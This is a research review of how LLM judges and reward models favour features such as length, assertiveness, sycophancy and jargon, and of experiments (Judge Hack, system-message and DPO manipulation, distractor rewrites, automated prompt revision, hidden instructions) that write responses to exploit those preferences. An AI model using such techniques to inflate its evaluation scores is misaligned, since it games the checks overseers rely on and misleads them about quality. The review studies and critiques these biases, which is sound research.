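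A weight of 0.1 therefore gives a lift of about 5%. This increase is relative, so a response with a 50% chance of winning rises to 52.5%. The approximation is good here because the weights stayed below 0.25. Calderon and colleagues analyze lifts that come from score differences, measured in points on the seven-point scale. A response that scores three points higher than its rival gains three times as much in log-odds as one that scores one point higher. Their weights are therefore not comparable with those of Li and colleagues, whose features could differ by only one step.

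### What the regression found about judges and people

The study explained twelve preference mechanisms: people, two reward models, and nine LLM judges made from five language models with different prompts. With comparison values, the regression predicted the LLM judges' choices on 78% to 85% of new pairs, excluding position flips. It predicted the reward models' choices on just under 70% of new pairs and people's choices on 65.5%, or 66.0% with score differences.

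To check whether the regression captured preferences specific to GPT-4o, Calderon and colleagues compared it with other LLM judges. The regression predicted 80.0% of GPT-4o's choices, while the best judge built on another developer's model matched 76.8%. The regression therefore captured something particular to GPT-4o, though much of its accuracy reflects preferences that judges share.

The figure for human preferences is low, but the strongest direct LLM judge, which took a majority vote over eight prompts with ten worked examples each, also reached 66.0%. Most of these preferences were upvotes on Reddit and Stack Overflow, and votes probably depend on more than the text of a response.

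People's preferences also varied more with the domain than GPT-4o's did. Without the domain deviations, accuracy in predicting people's preferences dropped from 65.5% to 62.3%, but for GPT-4o it dropped only from 80.0% to 79.5%. One list of features for all queries can therefore work well for exploiting a judge, but correcting a judge towards people's preferences requires a separate list for each subject.

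Among the shared features, people gave the most weight to clarity, authority and confidence. Both people and LLM judges favored depth of knowledge and expertise. Accuracy and factuality were among GPT-4o's top features but had no weight for people, and helpfulness ranked high only for the language models. Calderon and colleagues suggest that non-expert voters favor answers that sound expert because they can't easily check the facts. Many of the largest weights were on domain-specific features. For example, concealment had a large weight in one reward model on safety questions, but it has little relevance to recipes.

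The accuracy result fits Li and colleagues' finding of a weaker response to errors, but it has another possible explanation. Answers that show expertise are usually accurate too, and when two features nearly always occur together, a sparsity penalty tends to give one most of the weight and the other none. A weight of zero for accuracy therefore doesn't prove that people are indifferent to it, since the weight for expertise may include some of accuracy's effect.

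Two details of the data also limit the comparison. The preferences in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4, so one of the eight "human" domains contains a model's preferences. The Reddit and Stack Overflow pairs match responses of similar length by design, so they reveal little about how much weight anyone gives to length.

### Sparse autoencoders

Calderon and colleagues' method needs a language model to label every pair on many features, and the whole project cost about $2,000 for 6,400 pairs. A sparse autoencoder finds features without these labels or a list of features to start from. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applied one to human preferences, and *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* extended the approach to LLM judges.

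The method starts from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's gives 1,536 numbers that describe how the two differ, but none has an obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild each difference from a limited set of components. Movva and colleagues used 32 components and allowed about four per pair. With these limits, a component tends to stand for one recognizable difference, such as whether a response refuses the request.

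A language model then reads five pairs in which a component is especially strong and writes a short description of that component. A second model applies the description to other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if its answers track the component's strength. Finally, a regression estimates how the feature changes the probability of winning, with the difference in length held fixed.

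Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets and found that people in different settings reward opposite things. Chatbot Arena users were 31 percentage points less likely to choose a response that refused the request, and 19 points more likely to choose one with headings, lists and bold text. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of human votes on helpfulness and harmlessness, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. Reddit users favored slang and informal language. The features also matched the reasons people gave fairly well. Among 5,000 pairs with a written explanation, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

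*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* compared five ways to extract 32 features from pairs that GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had judged. It then counted the features whose descriptions passed the check. The sparse autoencoder produced 18 such features, and principal component analysis, an older technique that finds the directions in which the data vary most, produced 4.

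The sparse autoencoder's readable features missed much of what drives the judges. The paper measures prediction by AUC, the probability that a regression ranks a random pair in which the first response won above a random pair in which it lost. Guessing scores 0.5. The sparse autoencoder's features scored 0.61 to 0.66, depending on the judge. Features from a neural network trained on the judge's choices scored 0.81 to 0.84, but few of them were readable, since at most 6 of the 32 had a description that passed.

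Even so, the readable features revealed differences that few researchers would have listed. All three judges preferred responses built around concrete structures and measurable processes, while people preferred flexibility and openness to uncertainty. The features also helped explain a known bias, judges favoring models from their own family. GPT-5.1 chose responses from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where it chose the OpenAI response and people did not, the feature for refusing or fulfilling harmful requests was active. Some of the apparent favoritism may therefore come from shared standards for refusals.

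The paper's results for academic and legal advice, mentioned in the first section, need more caution. GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit voters on only about 30% of these pairs. Noisy votes would pull agreement towards 50%, not below it, so either the voters consistently rewarded what GPT-5.1 disliked or something went wrong with the data. Calderon and colleagues also used legal questions from Reddit, and GPT-4o agreed with the voters on 63.5% of those pairs.

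The two papers that use sparse autoencoders also have limitations. Embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct, so both papers removed questions with an objective answer and could not have found the weight on accuracy that the earlier regressions did. Both also estimate the effect of one feature at a time and control only for length. If formal responses are usually more detailed as well, the estimated effect of each feature includes some of the effect of the other. A regression on all the features together would at least try to separate them.

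### Searching the judge's mistakes

Some researchers look for features only in verdicts that seem wrong. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, used a strong model, which they call the teacher, to search for the biases of a weaker judge. The search begins with pairs that have a known right answer and a list of seven known biases. It repeats these steps up to four times:

1. The teacher rewrites the wrong response in each pair to appeal to one of the biases on the list, without making it correct.
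2. The judge compares the pairs and explains its choices. Where it picks the wrong response, it must explain its reasoning further.
3. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases they suggest and merges duplicates.
4. For each new candidate, the teacher rewrites the wrong responses in JudgeBench. If the judge's error rate goes up, the candidate joins the list.

BiasScope thus relies on the judge's explanations, which *The Silent Judge* found to be a poor guide. But BiasScope uses them only to generate ideas and then tests each idea by changing the responses. It could still miss an influence that the explanations never mention.

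Lai and colleagues applied the method to seven open models. The number of biases they found ranged from 14 in Qwen3-8B to 48 in the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. These included preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that repeat the source text exactly. Rewriting the wrong responses to appeal to these biases raised the judges' error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

The counts are less reliable than they look. A bias passes if the rewrite raises the error rate at all, which a rewrite with no systematic effect would do nearly half the time by chance. Lai and colleagues then measured the average rise on the same dataset they had used to select the biases, which inflates that average. The counts also vary with the teacher. For Llama-3.1-8B, the method found 29 biases with one teacher, 19 with another and 9 with a third.

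Length may also explain part of the effect. On RewardBench, the rewritten responses raised Llama's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. When Lai and colleagues shortened them to about their original length, the error rate fell to 27.9%. They conclude that length is not the main cause, because responses rewritten only to be longer lost their whole advantage when shortened. But most of the rise disappeared in both cases, and shortening a response may also remove the passage that appealed to the bias, so the test can't separate the effect of length from that of the bias.

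The biases seem to carry over to other judges. Lai and colleagues used ten biases they had found in Qwen2.5-1.5B to build JudgeBench-Pro, a set of 1,178 harder response pairs. GPT-4o chose the wrong response on 74.7% of them, and Doubao-Seed-1.6 on 20.4%. GPT-4o's figure overstates how often it would err on ordinary pairs, because the set includes only pairs that had misled Qwen3-32B whichever response came first.

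*Auditing the Judge*, a 2026 paper, introduces HUB-J, a method that defines a judge's mistakes by human preference, whereas BiasScope defines them by the correct answer. HUB-J looks for candidate features in pairs on which the judge and people disagree. Then, in pairs on which they agree, it changes the responses in a controlled way and measures how far the judge's decision moves. Starting from agreement makes sense because a changed verdict then departs from the human choice. The paper reports that the method found both known and new biases, and that the strength of each bias varied between judges. It also uses the measured strengths to correct verdicts.

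Fixed lists of biases are still useful alongside these searches because they make results comparable across judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges on the same 12 biases and found that even strong ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several. The table compares the methods.

| Method | Source of the features | Evidence that a feature matters | Main cost |
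|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Researchers' list | Weight in a regression on all features | Ratings of every response; misses anything not listed |
| Calderon and colleagues | A model's proposals | Weight in a regression, by domain | Many model calls per pair |
| Movva and colleagues | Differences between embeddings | Effect of one feature with length fixed | Much of the signal stays unexplained |
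| Lai and colleagues | The judge's errors and explanations | Higher error rate after a rewrite | Known right answers and many rewrites |
| *Auditing the Judge* | Disagreements with people | Change in the judge's decision after an edit | Human votes and controlled edits |

### Limits of feature weights

A regression can only give weight to features that vary in its data. Movva and colleagues call these the measurable preferences of a dataset. In one of their datasets, PRISM, the responses came from 21 different models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether they answered. In another, Community Alignment, a single model wrote four deliberately diverse responses, which differed mostly in content, such as luxury or budget travel. A judge that strongly penalizes refusals would show that bias on PRISM but might not show it on Community Alignment.

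The regressions of Li and Calderon are also linear, so each feature adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the other features are. In real preferences, a feature's effect may depend on the others. A judge may reward confidence in a correct answer and punish it in a wrong one, and the regression coefficient would then be an average of the two effects, possibly close to zero. Extra detail may help a short answer and hurt a long one. Calderon and colleagues accepted this limit because people find a linear model with few features easier to understand.

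The weights also depend on the regression's settings. When Calderon and colleagues changed the penalties, the number of features with a nonzero weight changed considerably. The features with the largest weights stayed roughly the same, so the highest-weighted features are more trustworthy than the rest.

Apart from word counts, every feature value in these regressions comes from a language model's reading of the responses. Gemini-1.5-Pro labelled the features for Calderon and colleagues and was also one of the judges they explained. With comparison values, the regression predicted Gemini's choices better than any other judge's, at 84.1% with a plain prompt and 85.0% with step-by-step reasoning. We would expect this if the labels reflected how Gemini itself judges clarity and expertise. People may understand these terms differently, and some of the regression's lower accuracy at predicting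 their choices may come from that mismatch rather than from less consistent preferences.

A weight is a correlation. A regression can control only for features that are on its list and correctly labelled, and no one can be sure that a list is complete. If confidence has a large weight only because confident responses tend to be more accurate, making a response sound more confident will not make the judge prefer it. Calderon and colleagues say that their method is not causal. They, like Li and colleagues, therefore had language models write new responses that displayed the features with the largest weights, and gave these responses to the judge.

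## Writing responses that a judge prefers

To test whether the features with the largest weights influence a judge, researchers have a language model write feature-guided responses, which are written to display those features.

A developer could use the same procedure to inflate a model's score on a leaderboard that uses an LLM judge. Instructing the model to include features the judge prefers could raise its rank even if its answers are no more accurate than before.

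### The Judge Hack experiment

Calderon and colleagues ran this test on 400 queries, 50 from each of their eight domains, that they had not used to estimate the weights. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-1.5-Flash, wrote responses under three kinds of prompt:

- **Plain.** The prompt contained only the query and an instruction to respond to it.
- **Top features.** The prompt also defined four features and asked the model to consider them. These were the features with the judge's largest weights in the query's domain.
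- **Random features.** The prompt had the same form, but the four features were a random draw from those of the domain.

The prompts did not mention a judge or a competing response. Three judges then compared each response written with features against a plain response to the same query, which made 4,800 comparisons. The judges were Gemini-1.5-Pro, GPT-4o and QRM, a reward model with eight billion parameters. The two LLM judges saw every pair in both orders and had to choose a winner each time, so each of their ties is a position flip. QRM scores each response separately, so order can't affect its scores and it almost never ties.

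| Judge | Writer | Top features: win / tie / loss | Win rate | Random features: win / tie / loss | Win rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | GPT-4o-mini | 76.2 / 19.3 / 4.5 | 85.9% | 51.5 / 27.3 / 21.2 | 65.1% | 20.8 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | Gemini-1.5-Flash | 46.9 / 33.0 / 20.2 | 63.4% | 27.7 / 32.8 / 39.5 | 44.1% | 19.3 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 38.8 / 59.8 / 1.5 | 68.7% | 27.0 / 63.2 / 9.8 | 58.6% | 10.1 |
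| GPT-4o | Gemini-1.5-Flash | 20.1 / 74.6 / 5.3 | 57.4% | 13.9 / 63.7 / 22.4 | 45.8% | 11.6 |
| QRM | GPT-4o-mini | 54.7 / 0.7 / 44.5 | 55.1% | 43.5 / 1.3 / 55.2 | 44.1% | 11.0 |
| QRM | Gemini-1.5-Flash | 49.7 / 0.8 / 49.5 | 50.1% | 35.8 / 0.5 / 63.7 | 36.0% | 14.1 |

### What the random features control for

Telling a model to consider any four features changes its response. The model may write more, organize its answer differently or drift away from the query. With Gemini-1.5-Pro as judge, random features gave GPT-4o-mini a win rate of 65.1% over plain responses, but gave Gemini-1.5-Flash only 44.1%. The win rate of 85.9% therefore includes a gain unrelated to the judge's weights. Subtracting the win rate for random features removes this effect, and the difference measures what knowledge of the features adds. The difference is positive in all six rows.

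The gap also suggests that the weights identified what QRM rewards, even though its top features produced win rates of only 55.1% and 50.1%. Random features made responses clearly worse in QRM's scoring, and QRM's own top features made up for the loss. Win rates were 11.0 and 14.1 points higher with the top features than with random ones, a difference of three to four standard errors if we treat the two sets of comparisons as independent. But a developer who used the weights would have gained little or nothing over a plain prompt. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is about 2.5 percentage points, so even 55.1% is only two standard errors above parity.

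The random control may be a little too easy to beat. The features that Calderon and colleagues found for safety questions include "ethical blindness" and "misinformation", and a writer told to consider these may produce an odd answer. A harder test would use sensible features that the judge gives little weight.

The experiment also doesn't show that each judge needs its own list. In the published weights, which come from score differences, the four largest shared weights of Gemini-1.5-Pro and GPT-4o belong to the same features: depth of knowledge, usefulness, helpfulness and expertise. QRM's list starts with neutrality, focus, relevance and professionalism. Judge Hack used weights from comparison labels and included domain-specific features, so the lists the writers received would have differed somewhat from these. Still, responses written for Gemini-1.5-Pro might have done about as well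 with GPT-4o. To find out, a researcher would have to show each judge the responses written for the others.

### GPT-4o's ties

GPT-4o contradicted itself on 60% to 75% of the pairs, whereas the LLM judges that Calderon and colleagues studied flipped on about 10% to 30% of the original pairs from Reddit and other sources. Two answers from a small model to the same query are probably much more alike than two answers from different people, and judges flip more often on close pairs. Random variation alone can't produce a flip rate above 50%, so the order of the responses must have decided many of GPT-4o's verdicts.

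Ties count as half a win, so they pull a win rate towards 50%. That explains much of the contrast between the two LLM judges. Among the pairs without a flip, GPT-4o chose GPT-4o-mini's top-feature response 96% of the time and Gemini-1.5-Pro chose it 94% of the time. GPT-4o gave no consistent verdict on most pairs, but it almost never preferred the plain response. The 96% overstates the effect of the features, though, since the pairs without a flip are likely to be those on which the two responses differed most.

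The flips matter even more in a benchmark that shows each pair in only one order. If all of GPT-4o's flips on GPT-4o-mini's responses favored whichever response came first, position would affect the win rate more than the features would. The top-feature response would win 98.6% of comparisons if it always came first and 38.8% if it always came second.

### More than four features at work

The four weights can't fully explain the highest win rate in the experiment, 85.9%, which came from Gemini-1.5-Pro judging GPT-4o-mini's top-feature responses. Calderon and colleagues report that every weight in their models is below 0.25. If a guided response beats the plain one on all four features, its log-odds therefore rise by less than 4 × 0.25 = 1, which means a win probability of at most 73%.

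The control with random features shows that part of the excess comes from the instruction itself. The rest probably comes from features that were not among the four. A model trying to sound like an expert will usually also add information and specific detail, which Gemini-1.5-Pro rewards too. Judge Hack confirms that using the weights to guide writing produces responses the judge prefers, but it can't show which feature made the difference. It also can't separate the effects of style and substance, because a response written for depth of knowledge may really contain more knowledge.

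### Manipulation by system message and fine-tuning

Li and colleagues had already tried something similar in 2024 with two judges that are now old, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. They used their regression to identify the three properties that each judge rewarded most for a given kind of task, then asked for those properties in a system message (a standing instruction that precedes the user's query). Another version asked for the three properties the judge rewarded least. Four models answered the 805 queries of AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that measures a model's win rate against reference answers by GPT-4-Turbo. The table gives the win rates in percent.

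| Model answering | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge: no message | Top three | Bottom three | GPT-4-Turbo as judge: no message | Top three | Bottom three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 42.71 | 55.59 | 39.51 | 13.87 | 13.30 | 8.77 |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 17.08 | 31.55 | 15.06 | 10.32 | 11.03 | 9.90 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 13.66 | 42.49 | 12.97 | 9.18 | 11.94 | 6.06 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 50.00 | 81.94 | 52.04 | 50.00 | 50.76 | 22.08 |

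GPT-4-Turbo's score starts at exactly 50% because the reference answers are its own. One system message raised that score to 81.94% when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, but the corresponding message raised it by less than one point when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge.

The experiment had no control with random features, but the message with the bottom three properties can partly serve as one. GPT-4-Turbo scored 52.04% with that message when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, so just adding a system message did not cause the 32-point rise. Some of the rise may still come from length, since longer answers are known to do better on AlpacaEval.

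Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo was easier to manipulate because it reasoned less well. Another explanation may lie in the properties themselves. In most kinds of task, GPT-4-Turbo gave some of its highest rewards to answers without severe errors. A model can easily follow an instruction to be friendly or detailed, but telling it to avoid severe errors doesn't give it the knowledge to do so. GPT-4-Turbo's ordinary answers also probably had most of the properties it rewards already, so instructions could do little to improve them but could make them much worse. The message with the bottom three properties cut its win rate by 28 points.

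Fine-tuning can build a judge's preferences into a model, so the model needs no special prompt. Li and colleagues used their regressions to label about 4,000 response pairs per judge, leaving out pairs where the predicted probability that the judge would prefer a given response was between 35% and 65%. They then trained Alpaca-7B and Alpaca-13B, two weak open models, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more probable and the other less probable. To train the models against the judge's preferences, they reversed the labels.

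Training towards GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences raised Alpaca-7B's win rate under that judge from 6.52% to 17.34%, and training against them lowered it to 4.08%. With GPT-4-Turbo as both target and judge, training towards its preferences raised the win rate from 3.08% to 4.10%, and training against them lowered it to 1.96%. Alpaca-13B's win rate moved in the same directions but rose less. These gains are weaker evidence of gaming than the results from the system messages, because the responses that a regression scores highly are often actually better, and a weak model may improve by learning from them.

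Li and colleagues inferred these preferences from pairwise choices under a very short prompt, but the preferences also carried over to MT-Bench, where the judge rates one response at a time. The top-three messages raised first-turn ratings by 0.08 to 0.37 points out of 10, depending on the model and the judge.

### Changing one feature at a time

A counterfactual pair, whose responses differ in only one feature as nearly as possible, gives a cleaner test than a response written to have several features. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* starts from pairs in which one response is known to be better and rewrites them so that superficial style favors the worse one. The rewriting is meant to preserve the quality of both responses. A judge that picks the more attractive response is then wrong, whereas in Judge Hack it might have been right.

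*RewardExplainer* (2026) applies a similar idea to reward models. It describes a model's preferences as small, specific edits instead of broad features like length or confidence, and identifies six edits that might let a response earn an undeserved reward. To build training data for correcting reward models, GPT-4o adds one of these edits to the worse response in a pair and changes as little else as possible. A filter then discards rewrites that lack the intended edit or that make the worse response as good as the better one. Otherwise, a researcher could mistake a real improvement for a successful manipulation.

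### Pairwise and pointwise judging

The effect of a feature may also depend on the judging format. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with "distractor features", which make a response more appealing but are irrelevant to the criterion the judge is supposed to apply. Adding a distractor doesn't change how well a response meets that criterion, so the judge has been distracted if its evaluation changes.

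The researchers studied three distractors: assertiveness (a confident and authoritative tone), prolixity (dense and elaborate wording), and sycophancy (flattery or excessive agreement). The judges were four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, two with 3 billion parameters and two with more than 70 billion. For pairwise comparison, the researchers combined the judge's probabilities over both orders of the two responses and allowed ties. For pointwise scoring, the judge rated each response from 1 to 7.

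One test used 400 prompts, each with three formatting instructions that a program can check, such as to write exactly three paragraphs. The judges had only to assess how well the responses followed these instructions. When two responses followed all three and differed only in a distractor, the right verdict was a tie. The judges gave both responses the same pointwise score on 85% to 93% of the pairs, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of the pairwise comparisons. Their pairwise choices leaned towards the response with the distractor.

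Distractors also helped worse responses. Tripathi and colleagues took responses that broke one, two or all three formatting instructions, made them more assertive, and compared them with responses that broke none. The two larger judges became much less accurate in pairwise comparison, especially when the assertive response broke only one or two instructions. Their pointwise accuracy barely changed.

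The best-known result comes from MT-Bench. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which response each judge preferred, had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the other to add a distractor, and asked the judge again. The prompt told o3-mini to keep all facts and figures, including wrong ones. On average, the judges switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but only about 9% of the time under pointwise scoring. Large judges switched no less often than small ones. Llama-3.3-70B switched on 37.8% of pairs and Llama-3.2-3B on 32.8%.

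These figures may overstate the effect of the distractors. The pairwise rates were almost identical for the three features, at 35.5% for assertiveness, 35.2% for prolixity and 34.9% for sycophancy. This is surprising for such different changes, but we would expect it if much of the effect came simply from having o3-mini rewrite the text. Many of the original responses came from much weaker models, such as LLaMA-13B, and o3-mini may have made them more fluent whatever it was told to add. A neutral rewrite would have measured the effect of rewriting alone, as the random features do in Judge Hack.

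The results for pointwise scoring may partly reflect a lack of sensitivity. A judge that gives most responses the same score will seldom be swayed by style, but it will also miss differences in quality. The leaderboard test by Tripathi and colleagues suggests that this happened. They ranked the six MT-Bench models from the judges' verdicts, made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, and ranked them again. In the pairwise ranking, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B climbed considerably. The pointwise ranking shifted less, but it was of little use because its three lowest models included GPT-4, which was generally considered the strongest of the six.

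*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about which format to use. It measures reliability, or how well a ranking of models would hold up with other questions and judges, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With pairwise comparison in both orders, one judge could reach 0.986 given enough questions, and 24 questions were enough for 0.93. With a generic pointwise rubric, one judge could not get past 0.623 however many questions it scored, though MT-Bench's own scoring prompt raised that limit to 0.798. The paper also reports that if an evaluation uses only one order, its position bias is 1.23 times as large as the typical difference it is meant to detect.

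The two results are compatible because a reliable judge can still be easy to manipulate. Direct comparison makes small differences in quality or tone visible. If a judge always rewards an assertive tone, its rankings will be highly reliable, but a response can still easily gain rank by sounding more assertive.

Pairwise comparison can also make a judge pick a winner between responses it scores almost equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the average gap between two responses' pointwise scores was only 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither judge scored one set of responses significantly higher than the other. Both still picked winners when they had to choose, but their choices were often unstable on questions where the scores were almost equal. On such pairs, even a feature with a small weight could decide the verdict.

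### Newer judges and repeated rewriting

Calderon and colleagues, Li and colleagues and Tripathi and colleagues tested judges from 2024 or earlier. Related tests on judges from 2026 suggest that persuasive additions still work. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) studies judges that assess answers about images. On one measure, where higher is better, Gemini 3 Flash scored 40.6% when it saw only the answer and between 30.2% and 33.0% when the answer came with an explanation. GPT-5.4 mini fell from 17.7% to about 14%. The smaller open judge Qwen3-VL-8B fell much further, from 40.6% to between 12.5% and 17.7%.

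The same paper repeated the test with a blank image in place of the real one. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 52.1% to as low as 27.1%, and GPT-5.4 mini from 58.3% to as low as 42.7%. Both drops are larger than those with the real image, so an explanation may influence a judge most when it can't check the answer.

A writer can also revise in response to the judge's feedback instead of working from a list of features. In *Review Arcade* (2026), a language model revised scientific papers over ten rounds, each time using a review by an LLM. When the model was told not to make profound changes to the content, 36% of the papers ended with a higher score and 22% with a lower one. The increase was statistically significant, but the risk of a lower score was considerable.

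Scores changed by similar amounts when the instructions did not forbid changes to the content, which suggests that most of the gain came from presentation. That alone doesn't make it gaming, because a clearer paper is a better one. *Review Arcade* leaves open whether the gain counts as gaming and points out that the answer depends on how far human reviewers themselves look past presentation.

The risk grows when a program does the revising and keeps whatever raises the score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes cases from working systems in which software revised an AI agent's prompts to get better verdicts from a judge. Some of the resulting prompts imitated the judge's own phrasing, which the software could find by trial and error without anyone identifying it beforehand. Other attacks use instructions hidden in a response or wording found by automated search, as in *Turning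 Bias into Bugs* (2026).

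## Testing whether people share the judge's preference

A response can win more often because it has improved or because it suits the judge. In Judge Hack, GPT-4o-mini had a win rate of 85.9% with Gemini-1.5-Pro as judge when it was instructed to consider four features. If people reading the same pairs also chose the responses written with that instruction about 86% of the time, the features made those responses better by the readers' standard, whereas a rate of only 50% would mean that the instruction exploited the judge.

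The test is to show the same pairs of responses to people and to the judge, and compare how often each prefers the response with more of the feature. If the judge prefers it on 60 of 100 pairs and people prefer it on 35, the difference of 25 measures how much more the judge leans towards the feature than people do. The judge and people may disagree on more than 25 pairs, though. If both prefer the response with more of the feature on the same 25 pairs, the judge alone prefers it on another 35 and people alone on another 10, so they disagree on 45. Some of these disagreements are errors that cancel out, and only the difference between the rates shows a lean in one direction.

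### What the response-writing experiments leave open

Calderon and colleagues did not run this test on their guided responses. Only the judge whose weights had supplied the features scored each response, and the six people in the study only labelled features in existing pairs. Some of the gain might still be real, since people, like LLM judges, give a lot of weight to depth of knowledge and expertise.

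Li and colleagues did collect human verdicts in their experiment with system messages. Two of the researchers judged answers to 80 of the AlpacaEval queries, again against reference answers by GPT-4-Turbo. The table gives the win rates in percent.

| Model answering | No message | Top three properties | Bottom three properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 35.00 | 38.75 | 32.50 |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 28.75 | 28.75 | 23.75 |
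| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 23.75 | 25.00 | 3.75 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 50.00 | 50.00 | 35.00 |

GPT-4-Turbo's win rate rose by 32 points when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge and not at all when people were. This comparison shows whether people share GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences only if they read the responses written for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and they probably didn't. Li and colleagues say that the system messages asked for the properties "the judge" preferred, and in this part of the experiment the judges were people. The two LLM judges also had different lists of properties, so testing both lists on people would have produced two sets of human results, and the paper has only one. The responses people read were most likely written to suit human preferences, although Li and colleagues never say so outright.

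On that reading, the results show that it is not very easy to write to please people. The largest gain was 3.75 points, or three queries out of 80, and the standard error of each win rate is around 5 points. Asking for the properties people liked least had a clearer effect, cutting GPT-3.5-Turbo's wins from 19 to 3. Li and colleagues conclude that manipulation also works on human judges, but their figures support this only for making responses worse.

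### Building pairs that differ in one feature

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) provide clearer evidence in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They showed counterfactual pairs to people, reward models and LLM judges to study five features: length, structure (mainly the use of lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They call a response vague if it touches on many aspects of a subject without giving detail about any.

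GPT-4o first answered each query. It then rewrote its answer to increase one feature, for example by making it longer while changing nothing else, and rewrote the result to reduce the same feature. The pair consists of the two rewrites. Because both versions are rewrites, this procedure, called RATE, addresses a problem in the MT-Bench test by Tripathi and colleagues, where a judge might have preferred the altered response simply because a strong model had rewritten it.

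The control is imperfect because language models can't change one feature alone. In the paper's example of length, a short sentence lists three benefits of exercise. The longer version adds a recommended duration and mentions resistance training and cortisol, all in stiff academic prose, so it has more information and jargon as well as more words. The appendix prints the same prompt for removing structure as for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error, since the printed prompt would leave lists in place.

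Each feature had 100 queries. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated queries that express an opinion on, for example, whether modern art is lazy, because a model can only be sycophantic about a view that the user has stated. The queries for vagueness were about research on language technology.

Three people judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority decided. Most were online participants from the United States and the United Kingdom, but three of the paper's authors judged the pairs for vagueness because these needed specialist knowledge. They knew what the study was looking for and regarded a preference for vagueness on scientific questions as a clear flaw, so the human result for vagueness is less independent than the others.

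### Where reward models and people part

Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data, scored the pairs. The table shows how often they and the human majority preferred the version with more of each feature.

| Feature | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often |
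| Sycophancy | somewhat less often than people | about 50% |

Structure has the strongest effect on the reward models, but people like it just as much, so it isn't a bias relative to human preferences. Someone who looked only at the models' preferences would have wrongly singled it out as one.

Three LLM judges, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-3.7-Sonnet, also judged the pairs. Their choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness, and they chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time. The reward models did not show this preference for sycophancy, so a result for one kind of judge may not hold for the other.

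Bharadwaj and colleagues also report how often a model's choice conflicted with the human majority, which they call miscalibration. The reward models' miscalibration averaged 39.4% over the five features. Individual raters voted against the majority about 22% of the time. This comparison favors the raters, because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority.

A conflict rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often each side prefers the feature. On structure, the reward models conflicted with people on 12.6% of pairs, but two judges who each pick the structured version 89.5% of the time would conflict on only 19% even if their choices were otherwise unrelated. On jargon, the reward models conflicted with people on more than 50% of pairs, and unrelated choices at the rates in the table would produce about 49%. The reward models' verdicts on jargon therefore contained essentially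 no information about which version people would prefer.

### Length as a worked example

On length, 89 of the 100 pairs had a clear human majority. People preferred the longer response on 33.7% of these pairs, and the reward models preferred it on 60.1%. The models must therefore have picked the longer response against the human majority on at least 26.4% of these pairs, which is at least 44% of the pairs on which they picked the longer response.

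In log-odds, the scale of the feature weights, the rates are +0.41 for the models and −0.68 for people, so the effect differs in direction as well as size. With 89 pairs, the standard error of the human rate is 5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

The majority vote makes people look more decided than they were. On average, 71.9% of the raters sided with the majority on a length pair. Three raters tossing coins would average 75%, because at least two of them always agree. So people barely agreed with one another about particular length pairs, even though they leaned towards the shorter version overall.

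If agreement was similar whichever version won, these figures imply that the longer response received about 0.337 × 0.719 + 0.663 × 0.281, or 43%, of individual votes, and slightly less if some of the dissenting votes were ties. A developer who padded every answer would therefore win 60% of comparisons under these reward models but only about 43% of individual readers' votes. The reward models still clearly favor something people don't want, but the gap is 17 points instead of 26.

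### Tracing the gap to training data

To find out where the reward models' preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the five features in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one response was structured as a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. A model trained on these pairs could learn to treat both features as signs of quality.

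In the training data, responses with jargon won slightly more than half the time, but when counterfactual pairs isolated jargon, people chose the version with it only 20.9% of the time. This is plausibly because technical terms often appear in answers by people who know the subject. People may choose those answers for the knowledge, despite the terms, while a reward model learns to give the terms themselves higher scores.

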